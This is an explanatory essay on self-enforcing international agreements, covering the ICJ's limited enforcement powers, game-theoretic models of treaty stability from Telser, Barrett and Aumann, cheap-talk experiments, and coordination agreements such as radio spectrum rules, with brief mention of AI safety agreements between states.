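# Self-enforcing international agreements, and whether agreements on military power and AI safety can be self-enforcing

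## Agreements between states that no one can enforce

A self-enforcing international agreement is an agreement between states that each party keeps because doing so is in its own interest, given how the others would react to a breach. No outside body makes the parties comply. An externally enforced agreement holds because an outside body, such as a court backed by police, can compel or punish the parties. Most contracts between people or firms can be enforced this way, but treaties usually cannot. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have therefore studied at length when a treaty can hold by itself, often with pollution, trade or weapons in mind. The same problem now arises for agreements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

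### A contract and a treaty

Suppose a builder takes a deposit and never starts work. The customer can sue without the builder's consent, and if the builder ignores the judgment, the state can take the money from the builder's account. The state rarely has to do this, because builders usually comply when they know it can.

A state whose treaty partner has cheated can go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. But it cannot make the offender defend itself there, and if the offender loses, nobody can force it to bear the punishment, according to a chapter on environmental treaties from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The chapter concludes that international agreements have to be self-enforcing. The book *Economic Foundations of International Law* also assumes this, because there is no world government to enforce them.

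All 193 UN members belong to the International Court of Justice, but its judges can decide a dispute only if every state in the case has consented. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) lists three ways to consent. A state can accept the court's jurisdiction in general, towards any other state that has done the same. It can sign a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the court. Or it can agree to submit a particular dispute after it has arisen. More than 300 treaties give the court jurisdiction over some type of dispute, according to a 2025 United Nations budget document. General acceptance is rarer. Iceland's declaration of February 2026 brought the number to 75 states, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026). Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United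 Kingdom has a declaration in force in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. France and the United States have ended theirs, and China and Russia do not appear. So an opponent can take most of the states with the largest arsenals to the court only under a specific treaty clause or with their agreement.

A state that has consented to a court's jurisdiction can still refuse to take part in a case. In April 1984 Nicaragua brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice over military and paramilitary activities, including the laying of mines that restricted access to Nicaragua's ports. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction and lost on that point in November. The court's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, reports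 that the United States announced in January 1985 that it would take no further part. In June 1986 the judges found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and held that it must pay reparation. The United States also stayed away from the proceedings on the amount, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 before the judges had set a sum.

If the losing state does not comply with a judgment, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the winner turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". Nicaragua did so, and on 28 October 1986 the Council voted on a draft resolution calling for full and immediate compliance with the judgment (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). Eleven members voted for it and three abstained, but the United Nations record shows that the United States, a permanent member, vetoed it. *Justice Without Consequences?*,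 a 2026 editorial in the Jewish Exponent, claims that the Council has never used its Article 94 power to enforce a judgment. An editorial is weak evidence for that claim, but the Nicaragua vote shows why nobody should expect the power to work against a permanent member.

Smaller states defy the court too. On 19 November 2026 the judges found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority, the court's first such finding against a state. Six days later Myanmar's president, Min Aung Hlaing, told a government meeting that the country would not comply with requirements it considered inappropriate, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar will not comply with ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling* (2026). He did not say which ones, so it is too early to know how much of the ruling Myanmar will ignore. There is less doubt about Russia, which continues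 to attack Ukraine in violation of an order from the court, as the Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026) notes.

Despite these cases, states typically comply with the court's rulings, according to Better World Campaign, an advocacy group. Llamzon (2008) reviewed the court's final decisions since the Nicaragua case and found that how the court had obtained jurisdiction was a poor predictor of whether the losing state complied. Scholars had long expected compliance problems where the defendant's consent to jurisdiction was unclear. If that is right, a good deal of compliance happens without enforcement and must have another explanation.

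Outside enforcement comes in degrees. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, treat it as a choice for a treaty's drafters, who can add binding arbitration, give domestic courts a role, or leave the parties to police each other. They also suggest that coercion can crowd out self-enforcement, so that some agreements would work less well with a stronger enforcer. Their evidence for crowding out comes from studies of individual contracting, and they acknowledge that they apply it to states by analogy. Drafters still have little outside force to use against a powerful state that has decided to break a deal on weapons.

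### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Whether a party does better by keeping a deal depends on what the other parties do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. It defines a *game* by its players, the choices open to each, and the *payoff* each gets from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that is higher the more the player wants that outcome. It covers everything the player cares about, which for a government may include money, security and its own survival.

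A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for any of the players.

This gives a minimum test for a self-enforcing agreement: mutual compliance has to be a Nash equilibrium, once one counts the parties' reactions to each other. (Stricter tests ask, for instance, whether the parties would really carry out the threats that hold the agreement together.)

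Take two states that have made a deal, each of which can keep it or break it. Four letters, which come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, describe what one side can get:

- **T** (temptation): it breaks the deal while the other side keeps it.
- **R** (reward): both keep it.
- **P** (punishment): both break it.
- **S** (sucker's payoff): it keeps the deal while the other side breaks it.

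Two comparisons then determine which outcomes are equilibria. A state compares R with T if the other side keeps the deal, and P with S if the other side breaks it. Mutual compliance is an equilibrium when R is at least as large as T, and mutual breach is one when P is at least as large as S. One side keeping the deal while the other breaks it is an equilibrium when T is at least as large as R and S is at least as large as P.

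The table applies this to five standard games. Each cell lists state A's payoff first and state B's second. Bold type marks the Nash equilibria.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Both keep | A keeps, B breaks | A breaks, B keeps | Both break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | R = P > T = S | **3, 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **3, 3** |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | **3, 3** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | **1, 1** |
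| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 2, 2 | **1, 3** | **3, 1** | 0, 0 |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | **2, 2** |

(The first, second and fourth games also have an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random with fixed odds. It can be left aside here.)

In **pure coordination**, each player only wants to make the same choice as the others. Breaking the agreement only means following another convention, which would be just as good if everyone followed it.

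The **stag hunt** is named after an example from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but safe prize. The game is also called a trust dilemma or an assurance game. Mutual compliance is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both sides. Mutual breach is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If we treat the numbers in the table as amounts, and *p* is the probability that the other side keeps the deal, then keeping it is worth 3*p* on average and breaking it is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping it is therefore better when *p* is above one half. A larger loss from being let down would raise that threshold.

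The **prisoner's dilemma** is the case that worries people most. The FAO chapter illustrates it with two countries that each decide whether to cut a pollutant that harms both. If B cuts its emissions, A does best by not cutting, since it gets cleaner air either way. If B does not cut, A still does best by not cutting. The same is true for B, so neither cuts, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cut. Trust does not help, because a state that is certain its partner will comply still gains by cheating.

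In **chicken**, two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. An agreement that both will swerve is not self-enforcing in a single play, because a driver who is sure the other will swerve prefers to go straight. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a state in a game of chicken would rather keep to an agreement that the other side has broken than break it too, because mutual breach is the worst outcome.

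In **deadlock**, both sides prefer mutual breach to mutual restraint. If two governments in this position fail to reach a treaty, it is because no treaty would benefit both, not because enforcement is lacking. An outside enforcer who held them to mutual restraint would leave both worse off, with a payoff of 1 each instead of 2.

The table treats the two sides as alike, but real states often differ. If A's preferences are those of the stag hunt and B's are those of the prisoner's dilemma, B will break the deal whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it will break the deal too. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that neither game is generally a good enough model of the conflict scholars have used it to explain, which arises because states have no authority above them. The table does leave a lot out, since each side chooses once, at the same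 moment, and never meets the other again. It is best read as a way of stating exactly what a government would have to want for a deal to hold or fail.

### What an enforcer would add

An outside enforcer can make keeping the deal the better choice for each country, whatever the other does. Suppose the two countries in the prisoner's dilemma could bind themselves to a fine of 2 for any breach, as in the FAO chapter's example. With the payoffs in the table, a country that breaks the deal while the other keeps it would get 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it gets by complying. If the other country breaks the deal, breaking it too would bring 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it gets by complying. Any fine larger than the gain from a breach is enough, but someone has to collect it.

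A penalty does little to deter cheating unless someone can detect the breach. *Verification* means finding out whether a party complies, and *enforcement* means making it comply. People discussing treaties often conflate the two. In this example, cheating gains 1 and the fine is 2. If inspectors detect a breach with probability *q*, the expected fine is only 2*q*, so they must catch more than half of all breaches for the fine to deter cheating.

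Compliance can also be verified without any penalty for violations, as at the ICJ. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes an amendment to the court's rules that spells out its power to order reports on whether states are following its interim orders, and adds a power to publish those reports. The Myanmar judgment likewise requires the government to report on its measures within two years, according to Outlook India's *'Inappropriate' ICJ Orders?* (2026). Such reports may show much of what Myanmar has done, but they cannot force it to take the remaining measures.

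### The side of the road and the missile limit

Two agreements show how much the payoffs matter. In the first, the drivers of a country agree to keep to the right. This rule hardly needs traffic police, because a driver who keeps left while oncoming traffic keeps right will soon crash. The penalty is immediate and falls on the person who broke the agreement, so nobody has to detect the breach, pass judgment or collect a fine. The agreement is useful because drivers then know which of two equally good equilibria to expect.

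In the second, two rival states agree that neither will hold more than 100 missiles. Suppose each would most like to be the only one with more, would next prefer that both keep to the limit, then an expensive race that leaves the balance where it was, and would least like to stay at 100 while the other builds. This ranking, T > R > P > S, is the prisoner's dilemma, and in a single play the limit fails even though both governments sincerely prefer it to a race. Breaking the limit does not put a state in immediate danger, as driving on the wrong side of the road does a driver. A fine would solve the problem, but there is no one to impose it, and a state strong enough to need a missile treaty may well have a veto in the only council that could try. Governments may also rank the outcomes differently. If they see no use in extra missiles as long as the rival has none, they may be in a stag hunt,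 where reassurance could be enough. If they want the missiles for use against some third country, they may be in deadlock.

The question is whether agreements to limit military power, or to hold back in AI development for safety, can last when only the parties themselves can enforce them. That depends partly on whether breaking such an agreement ever hurts the violator, as driving on the wrong side of the road does, or always benefits the violator in the short run. It also depends on how the other parties can respond. They can build missiles of their own, stop cooperating elsewhere or refuse to sign the next treaty. Any of these might take the place of a fine, provided that the others discover the breach and respond before the cheat has gained something they cannot undo. For AI, it is also unsettled which of the five games, if any, the competing governments and companies are playing.

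## What makes an agreement self-enforcing

Suppose two rivals agree to hold no more than 100 missiles each. Every year, each decides again whether to stay within the limit. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) generalizes from such decisions, defining a self-enforcing agreement as one in which each party judges for itself whether it is better off continuing the relationship or stopping it. A party stops only if what it gains now by stopping exceeds the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing. (In present value, a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today.) No outsider enforces the agreement, determines whether someone has violated it, assesses damages or imposes penalties.

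Suppose a supplier could save 5 by shipping faulty parts to a customer, who would then never order again. If the supplier expects future orders to be worth 8, it ships good parts. If the customer is about to close its factory and the remaining orders are worth only 3, the supplier ships faulty ones. The supplier is following Machiavelli's advice to rulers, which opens *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009). Machiavelli advised that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so would be against his interest and his reasons for promising no longer exist.

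The timing of future gains also matters, because those gains hold a party to the deal. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) analyses a series of agreements between two parties, where one can commit itself to the current agreement and the other can renege. In every efficient series, the terms eventually become as favourable as possible to the party that can renege. The prospect of these later rewards gives that party a reason to keep to the agreement in the meantime.

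Telser's rule covers one party weighing its own gains. A treaty must meet further conditions, because governments can make empty threats, forgive each other, conspire or refuse to sign.

### Breaking the deal alone

An agreement is self-enforcing only if no party gains by breaking it while the others keep it. In a simple example, ten states have factories that pollute the air they all breathe. Cutting pollution costs a state 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) analyses this kind of many-country prisoner's dilemma.

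If all ten cut, each gets 10 × 0.4 − 1 = 3. A state that breaks the deal saves 1 and loses only the 0.4 that its own cut would have brought it, so it gets 3.6. It would gain the same 0.6 however many others cut. A treaty that consists only of ten promises to cut therefore fails the test.

The states can threaten that if any one of them stops cutting, all the others will stop for good. Game theorists call this strategy *Grim*. Cheating would gain a state 0.6 in the first year but lose it 3 in every later year, so a state that cares enough about later years will comply.

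### Threats that the parties would carry out

A threat deters a state only if that state expects the others to carry it out. Suppose state A threatens war if state B takes more than its quota of fish. If B believes the threat, it keeps to the quota and A never has to fight. Neither gains by changing its own conduct alone, so the deal is a Nash equilibrium. But if B did exceed its quota, A would rather lose the fish than go to war. B can work this out, so the threat does not deter it.

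*Subgame perfection* is a stricter standard that rules out such deals. It requires that following the plan be in each party's interest at every point, including after a breach that nobody expected. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) use this standard to define which unwritten understandings between firms and employees are self-enforcing.

Grim meets this requirement. Once the other nine states have stopped cutting, a state that kept cutting would lose 1 and gain only 0.4, so it stops too. The better-known strategy of *tit-for-tat*, in which each side copies what the other did last time, does not meet it. If one of two states breaks the deal once and both then follow the rule, they take turns breaking it forever. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each would average 1.5 per round, and either could get 2 by not retaliating.

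This standard still allows too many outcomes. According to results known as the folk theorems, sufficiently patient states could sustain full cooperation in a group of any size. But they could also sustain a world in which everyone pollutes, because a state that expects the others always to break the deal does best to break it too. Barrett objects that a theory with a single round cannot explain how countries ever cooperate, and that a theory with endless repetition cannot explain why they sometimes fail to.

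### Punishers who would rather forgive

After a breach, Grim requires every state to pollute forever and get 0. But all ten states, including the nine victims, would prefer to forget the breach and go back to 3 each. If they can meet and agree to do that, a state that expects this has little reason to fear the punishment. An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if the states that have to punish would not all prefer to call the punishment off.

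Barrett's alternative is a strategy called *Getting-Even*. A state cuts its pollution unless another state has broken the deal more often than it has. After a single breach, the offender has to cut for one round while the others do not. In the ten-state case, the offender gets 3.6 in the round of the breach and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 in the round when it alone cuts. Its total over the two rounds is 3, compared with 6 if it had complied. The penalty is large enough to deter a breach, and it is more believable than Grim's because it ends.

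Getting-Even can't hold ten states together either, because the nine punishers would rather forgive the offender. While they punish, only the offender cuts, so each of them gets 0.4. If they forgive at once, each gets 3. Getting-Even can hold three states together, because full cooperation is then worth only 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 to each state, and the two punishers do better with the 0.4 they get while punishing.

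In general, let *c* be the cost of cutting, *b* the benefit that each state gets from any one state's cut, and *N* the number of states. A punisher gets *b* from punishing and *bN* − *c* from forgiving, so the punishment is believable only if

*N* ≤ 1 + *c*/*b*.

Here the limit is 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5, so three states. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, it would be 150. (In Barrett's model, cooperating also becomes more rewarding as more states join, which complicates the formula a little.) Having only a few states carry out the punishment would not help. The others would have to keep cutting pollution while the punishers polluted, so they would lose from the punishment and want to end it.

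This may underestimate how willing governments are to punish, since they sometimes do so out of anger, or to impress someone else, even when forgiving would serve them better. But they still have an incentive to forgive, and it grows with the number of states that the punishment hurts.

### Breaking the deal together

A group of parties can sometimes gain by breaking an agreement that none of them would break alone. For example, three states might promise not to attack one another. Peace is worth 2 to each. A lone attacker would lose to the other two and get 0, so no state attacks alone. But if two states attack the third together, they win and get 3 each, and neither would gain by calling off its own attack.

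In 1987 the economists Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a test, *coalition-proofness*, that rules out this pact. An outcome passes if no group of parties can all gain by deviating together while everyone else's conduct stays the same. A joint deviation counts only if it is itself safe against further betrayal by some of the group's members. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, two states that are both breaking the deal would gain by switching to restraint together, but each would then cheat, so mutual cheating passes the test. Barrett mentions the test but does not impose it, because it runs into technical problems in games that repeat forever.

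### Joining or staying out

Under international law, states are expected to keep the agreements they make, but no norm requires them to make any. A state that never signs a treaty cannot violate it, so Barrett treats *free-riding*, which means benefiting from a treaty without joining it, as a separate problem from non-compliance.

To isolate it, he assumes that every signatory complies, whatever its interests. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose together what is best for the group, and each outsider chooses for itself. In the ten-state case, outsiders never cut, and members cut only when there are enough of them to make it worthwhile, as the following table shows.

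| Members | Do members cut? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No (cutting would bring them −0.2) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | Yes | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | Yes | 3 | – |

If all ten countries are members and one leaves, the other nine keep cutting because they still do better than if they stopped, and the leaver gets 3.6 instead of 3. Members keep leaving for the same reason until three remain. If one of those three left, the other two would stop cutting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0, so all three stay. No outsider joins them, because joining would lower its payoff from 1.2 to 0.6. The only stable number of members is therefore three, the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, which is 2.5 here.

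The treaty of three yields a total gain of 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 1.2 = 9, out of a possible 30. It is also unfair, since each member gains a sixth of what each outsider gains. Each state wants a treaty to exist, but with other states as its members. Barrett points out that the decision to join is a game of chicken, although the decision to pollute is a prisoner's dilemma. If the ten states declared themselves one after another, the first seven would stay out and the last three would have to join.

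Suppose the treaty says it is void unless all ten countries join. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would be tempted to amend that clause, because they get 0 under it and could get 2.6 each by going ahead. Grim fails because of the same weakness. Barrett's pessimistic result also depends on it, since full cooperation would always be possible if members could bind themselves to carry out any threat.

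All ten states will stay in the treaty only if one state's departure would make cutting not worthwhile for the rest. This happens if the benefit is 0.11 instead of 0.4. If one state left, the other nine would each get 9 × 0.11 − 1 = −0.01 from cutting, so they would stop and the treaty would collapse. But full cooperation is now worth only 0.1 to each state. At a benefit of 0.4 it would be worth thirty times as much, but only three states would stay in the treaty. Barrett concludes that the international system can sustain the least cooperation where there is most to gain from it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had already found in two different models that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

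"Gain" here means the gain from acting together, compared with what countries would do separately. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has nearly every country as a member, and the benefits of a ban are enormous. Barrett considers it a case of small gains to cooperation all the same, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other did. (The protocol also restricts trade with non-members, which is one way for treaty terms to raise membership.)

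Barrett's result bears on an old dispute about why states mostly keep their treaties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes credit a norm of compliance and consider sanctions largely irrelevant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that compliance is high because states avoid agreements demanding enough to need enforcement. Barrett's model assumes that the norm holds completely, and the treaty of ten still shrinks to three. Three states could also cooperate fully under Getting-Even, so the norm doesn't raise that number. A member that cheats can do no worse than behave as if it had left, so a punishment that keeps members from leaving also keeps them from cheating. A good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that states can make difficult agreements hold.

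Barrett assumes that the remaining nine would stay together after a departure, which one could dispute. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) uses a rival idea of stability, the *gamma core*, in which a state or group that considers leaving expects the others to split up and each act for itself. In the ten-state case, a leaver would then get 0 instead of 3.6, and the full treaty would be stable. But the nine would each give up 2.6 by splitting up, and it is hard to see why they would. Barrett's assumption seems safer for governments that can meet and talk. The stable number of three depends on that assumption, on the ten states being identical, and on a benefit that no one can withhold from outsiders. Barrett himself says that trade agreements don't fit the model.

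### Aumann's objection

All of these tests take it for granted that the parties expect each other to do what they agreed. MacLeod and Malcomson credit the game theorist Robert Aumann with the idea, from 1974, of viewing the equilibria of games as self-enforcing agreements. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that some of them are nothing of the kind. His example is a stag hunt with these payoffs:

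| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A breaks the deal** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

As in any stag hunt, mutual compliance is the best equilibrium for both sides, but it is risky. With these payoffs, A should keep the deal only if the probability *p* that B keeps it is above 7/8. Above that threshold, A's expected payoff from keeping the deal, 9*p*, is greater than its expected payoff from breaking it, 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*).

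Suppose the two meet first and B promises to keep the deal. B wants A to believe the promise whether or not B means to keep it. If A believes it, B gets 9 instead of 0 by keeping its word, or 8 instead of 7 by breaking it. Since B would make the promise in either case, A learns nothing from it. If A doubted B before the meeting, it should doubt B just as much afterwards, and B should doubt A. Aumann concluded that their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" and that one cannot consider it self-enforcing.

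The objection applies whenever a party that intends to break the agreement would still prefer the other party to keep it (T > P in the usual notation, where T is the payoff from breaking the agreement alone and P is the payoff when both break it). It does not apply to drivers choosing a side of the road, because a driver who intends to keep left wants oncoming drivers to know that. It would apply to most arms limits, because a government that is secretly building missiles would prefer that its rival not build them.

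*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two properties of a promise. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to keep it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. B's promise is self-committing, because B does best to keep the deal if it thinks A will, but the promise is not self-signaling. Aumann holds that this makes the promise worthless, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate on the stag.

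Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if B decides what to do before speaking. But if B speaks before deciding, it may reason that A probably believed the promise, in which case keeping it is B's best choice.

The threat of retaliation can also make a promise informative about whether a party intends to keep it. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that agree to restrict their output, with a return to normal competition if either cheats. A firm that plans to cheat still wants the deal, because it profits for one period and then is no worse off than before. But if the punishment left a cheat sufficiently worse off than it would have been without a deal, only a firm that meant to comply would propose one. By the same logic, parties learn less about each other's intentions from a treaty that merely lapses after a breach than from one that makes cheats regret having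 signed.

### What happened in the laboratory

Clark, Kay and Sefton tested Aumann's claim on 160 people at the University of Manchester (*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, working paper 1997, journal version 2001). Each person played ten rounds by computer, with a different partner each time. The experiment used two games. In both, two players who took the risky option got 1,000 points each, and a player who took it alone got nothing. In the first game, the safe option paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the second, it paid 900 if the partner took the risky option and 700 if not, so a player who meant to play safe had a reason to encourage the partner to take the risk, which is the feature Aumann described. Some groups could exchange messages about their intentions before choosing.

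Players promised the risky, cooperative choice about equally often in both games. When both partners had promised it, both did so in 137 of 148 cases in the first game but only 32 of 130 in the second. A player needs to be seven eighths sure that the partner will cooperate in the second game, compared with four fifths in the first. This difference probably explains little of the gap, because people played the two games in much the same way without messages.

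In a third game, a player who meant to play safe preferred the partner to play safe too, so promises to cooperate should have been trustworthy. Pairs that agreed on the cooperative outcome kept to it on 18 of 25 occasions. However, players promised cooperation only about half the time, and many used their messages to agree on the safe outcome instead, which paid slightly less.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) found nearly the opposite with 252 participants in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote a message saying what they intended to do, and then both chose. The payoffs had Aumann's feature in all three versions of the game, and one version used his exact numbers multiplied by ten. After a promise to cooperate, both players cooperated in 282 of 315 cases. Without messages, both cooperated in only 16% of pairs. The result hardly changed when players stood to lose more if their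 partner let them down.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about order. When senders had to fix their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this, mutual cooperation fell to 38% of pairs. Results varied widely between groups of six. In one group every promise met with cooperation, and in another hardly any did. Under the most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without messages.

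Charness tested whether participants were simply reluctant to break a written promise by running a prisoner's dilemma with the same procedure. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairings but cooperated in only 7 of those 71. So people readily broke their word when doing so earned them more, and they kept it in the stag hunt because they expected the other side to believe it.

It is not clear why the two studies' results differ. Charness repeated the second Manchester game in Barcelona, with the same payoffs, and 101 of 120 pairs cooperated. Perhaps handwritten messages are more believable than computer ones, or there is less confusion when one player sends a message than when both do so at once. Yet in an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, two-way messages worked better than one-way ones, though the game lacked Aumann's feature. Charness draws no firm conclusion, and we can't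 learn much about governments from either study, since the players were mostly students with around ten dollars at stake.

I would not want to rest an arms treaty on either number, but that is the wrong use for them anyway.

Talk moved play towards cooperation in both cases, even where, by Aumann's argument, it should have had no effect. It had the least effect on people who doubted that the speaker still had a choice to make. A government that signs an arms limit after ordering the weapons is like Charness's senders who had chosen their move before sending a message, so its rivals would learn more from inspecting its factories than from its signature.

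### Whether retaliation counts as self-enforcement

Several of these arguments rely on punishment, and one might object that an agreement that relies on punishment does not enforce itself. Under a literal reading of Telser's definition, a party's only remedy is to end the relationship. Barrett goes further and treats the threat to harm a defector as part of the agreement, provided that the punishers would want to carry it out.

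Barrett's usage suits treaties better because it matters who punishes violations and why. A state that builds missiles in response to its rival's missiles is acting in its own interest, not under orders, so its threat is only as credible as its willingness to bear the burden of carrying it out. A court that can seize a debtor's money does not depend on the creditor's strength or patience. Scott and Stephan draw the line in the same place, since their examples of third-party coercion do not include retaliation by the parties.

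Telser's definition also excludes any outsider who determines whether a violation has occurred. This is stricter than necessary. An international inspectorate that reports a hidden missile factory informs the other parties of the violation but doesn't force anyone to close the factory. The agreement is still self-enforcing if those parties then respond in their own interest.

Chander and Tulkens doubt that the word "self-enforcing" adds anything to the older ideas of efficiency and stability. They are partly right, since most of the tests above are tests of stability. But the word also means that the parties have no one else to enforce the agreement, which a treaty's drafters need to know.

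Where drafters do have a choice, Scott and Stephan worry about crowding out, so they defend the practice of domestic courts, which generally do not enforce an international agreement unless its framers have clearly asked them to. Crowding out might happen, for example, between firms that trade regularly. Such firms often settle their disputes without lawyers, but if one sues over the first late delivery, the other may then do only what the contract requires.

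In the example of the ten polluting states, crowding out would have to be large to outweigh the benefits of coercion. An enforcer with power over all ten could get every state to cut by fining any that did not more than 0.6. Each state would then get 3, compared with an average of 0.9 across the ten under the self-enforcing treaty of three members. Coercion would have to destroy more than two thirds of the gain before the states were better off without it. Crowding out is more plausible where voluntary compliance already works well, as it may between two neighbours that have long dealt with each other, than where most states would otherwise stay out.

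## Agreements held by coordination payoffs

Some agreements need neither an enforcer nor a threat of retaliation, because a party that leaves loses a *coordination payoff*, the gain from doing what the others are doing, at once. Drivers get this payoff by keeping to the same side of the road, and states get it by sharing a radio plan or a set of flight procedures. These agreements are the easiest for states to keep, though not always easy to reach. Treaty drafters have sometimes added such a payoff to agreements that started without one.

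### What a state loses by leaving

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. Governments therefore divide up the radio spectrum in the Radio Regulations, a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They update the treaty every few years at a world conference, according to the FCC, the American communications regulator. Suppose the treaty reserves a band for aircraft navigation and one government lets its television stations use it. Its viewers get interference, its airports lose a clear channel, and equipment built for the world market does not suit its new use of the band. These losses begin with the first broadcast, before any other government reacts.

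*Coordination and Collaboration* (Stein 1982) describes a similar arrangement in civil aviation, the language rule of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governs nearly all international civil air traffic. Every control centre had to keep enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who did not speak the local language. A Mexican pilot could still speak Spanish to the controllers in Madrid, and a pilot who never left French airspace needed only French. But a pilot and a controller with no other language in common could always use English. A country that dropped the rule would risk collisions in its own airspace.

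Stein calls this a *dilemma of common aversions*. The parties all want to avoid the same outcome, such as an air disaster, and there is more than one way to avoid it. The prisoner's dilemma is the classic *dilemma of common interests*, in which the parties all want the same improvement but each would gain by cheating once they had it.

These problems call for different treaties. An arms limit has to define cheating, make sure the parties can observe it, and set up procedures for monitoring. Stein cites the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, and the International Coffee Agreement, whose members shared out a market and built an elaborate structure to police one another. Western Europe's common railway gauge needed no such provisions, because no railway gains by secretly laying track of a different width. A state that leaves a coordination agreement does so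 publicly, usually to push the others towards an arrangement it prefers.

Stein therefore uses "self-enforcing" more narrowly than Telser. In Telser's example, a supplier ships good parts because the customer would otherwise stop ordering. For Stein, an agreement is self-enforcing only if departing from it immediately hurts the party that departs, whatever the others do next.

Scholars disagree about how much of international politics consists of coordination problems. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation and showed that coordination problems can have very different properties. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, agreed that many problems resemble coordination but warned against concluding that states find cooperation easy in general, because the hard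 cases don't resemble it. His main example is pollution.

### One standard, two favourites

States that all want a common standard may still disagree about which one. Suppose A's manufacturers already build equipment to standard X and B's build to standard Y. Each government wants the two countries' equipment to work together but would prefer that the other side switch. A's payoff is listed first, and bold type again marks the equilibria.

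| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | **3, 2** | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | **2, 3** |

If a treaty adopts X, B gets 2 a year. It would get 3 if both used Y, but 0 if it switched alone. So B complies even if nobody inspects its factories.

Stein writes that a party that departs from such an agreement "hurts only itself", but in the table B's departure also lowers A's payoff from 3 to 0, a bigger drop than B's own. That gives B some leverage. If B refuses to use X for a year and A then gives in, B loses 2 during the standoff but gets 3 instead of 2 in every later year, so it recovers its loss after two years. A can make the same calculation, since it loses 2 in a year of standoff compared with giving in, and gains 1 a year if it wins.

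A standard that will last twenty years may therefore be worth fighting over, but one that will be obsolete in two is not. Fearon makes the point more generally in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, replying to writers such as Stein and Snidal. States that expect a deal to last a long time have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

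Stein describes two sorts of rule that could settle which party gets its way. Under the first, the outcome depends on who the parties are. His example is a crossing where Cadillacs always go first and Volkswagens wait, which he calls "coordination for the powerful". Under the second, it depends on circumstance. If the car on the right has priority, for example, each driver should get his way about half the time. States could similarly take turns or trade one standard against another.

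For radio, governments long relied on a third method: first come, first served. International meetings assigned parts of the spectrum to particular uses, and a country could then claim a free frequency by registering it with an international board. Other countries sometimes broadcast on a registered frequency while it was idle, which the rules forbade but governments tolerated. The Soviet Union searched the shortwave band for such gaps to broadcast propaganda.

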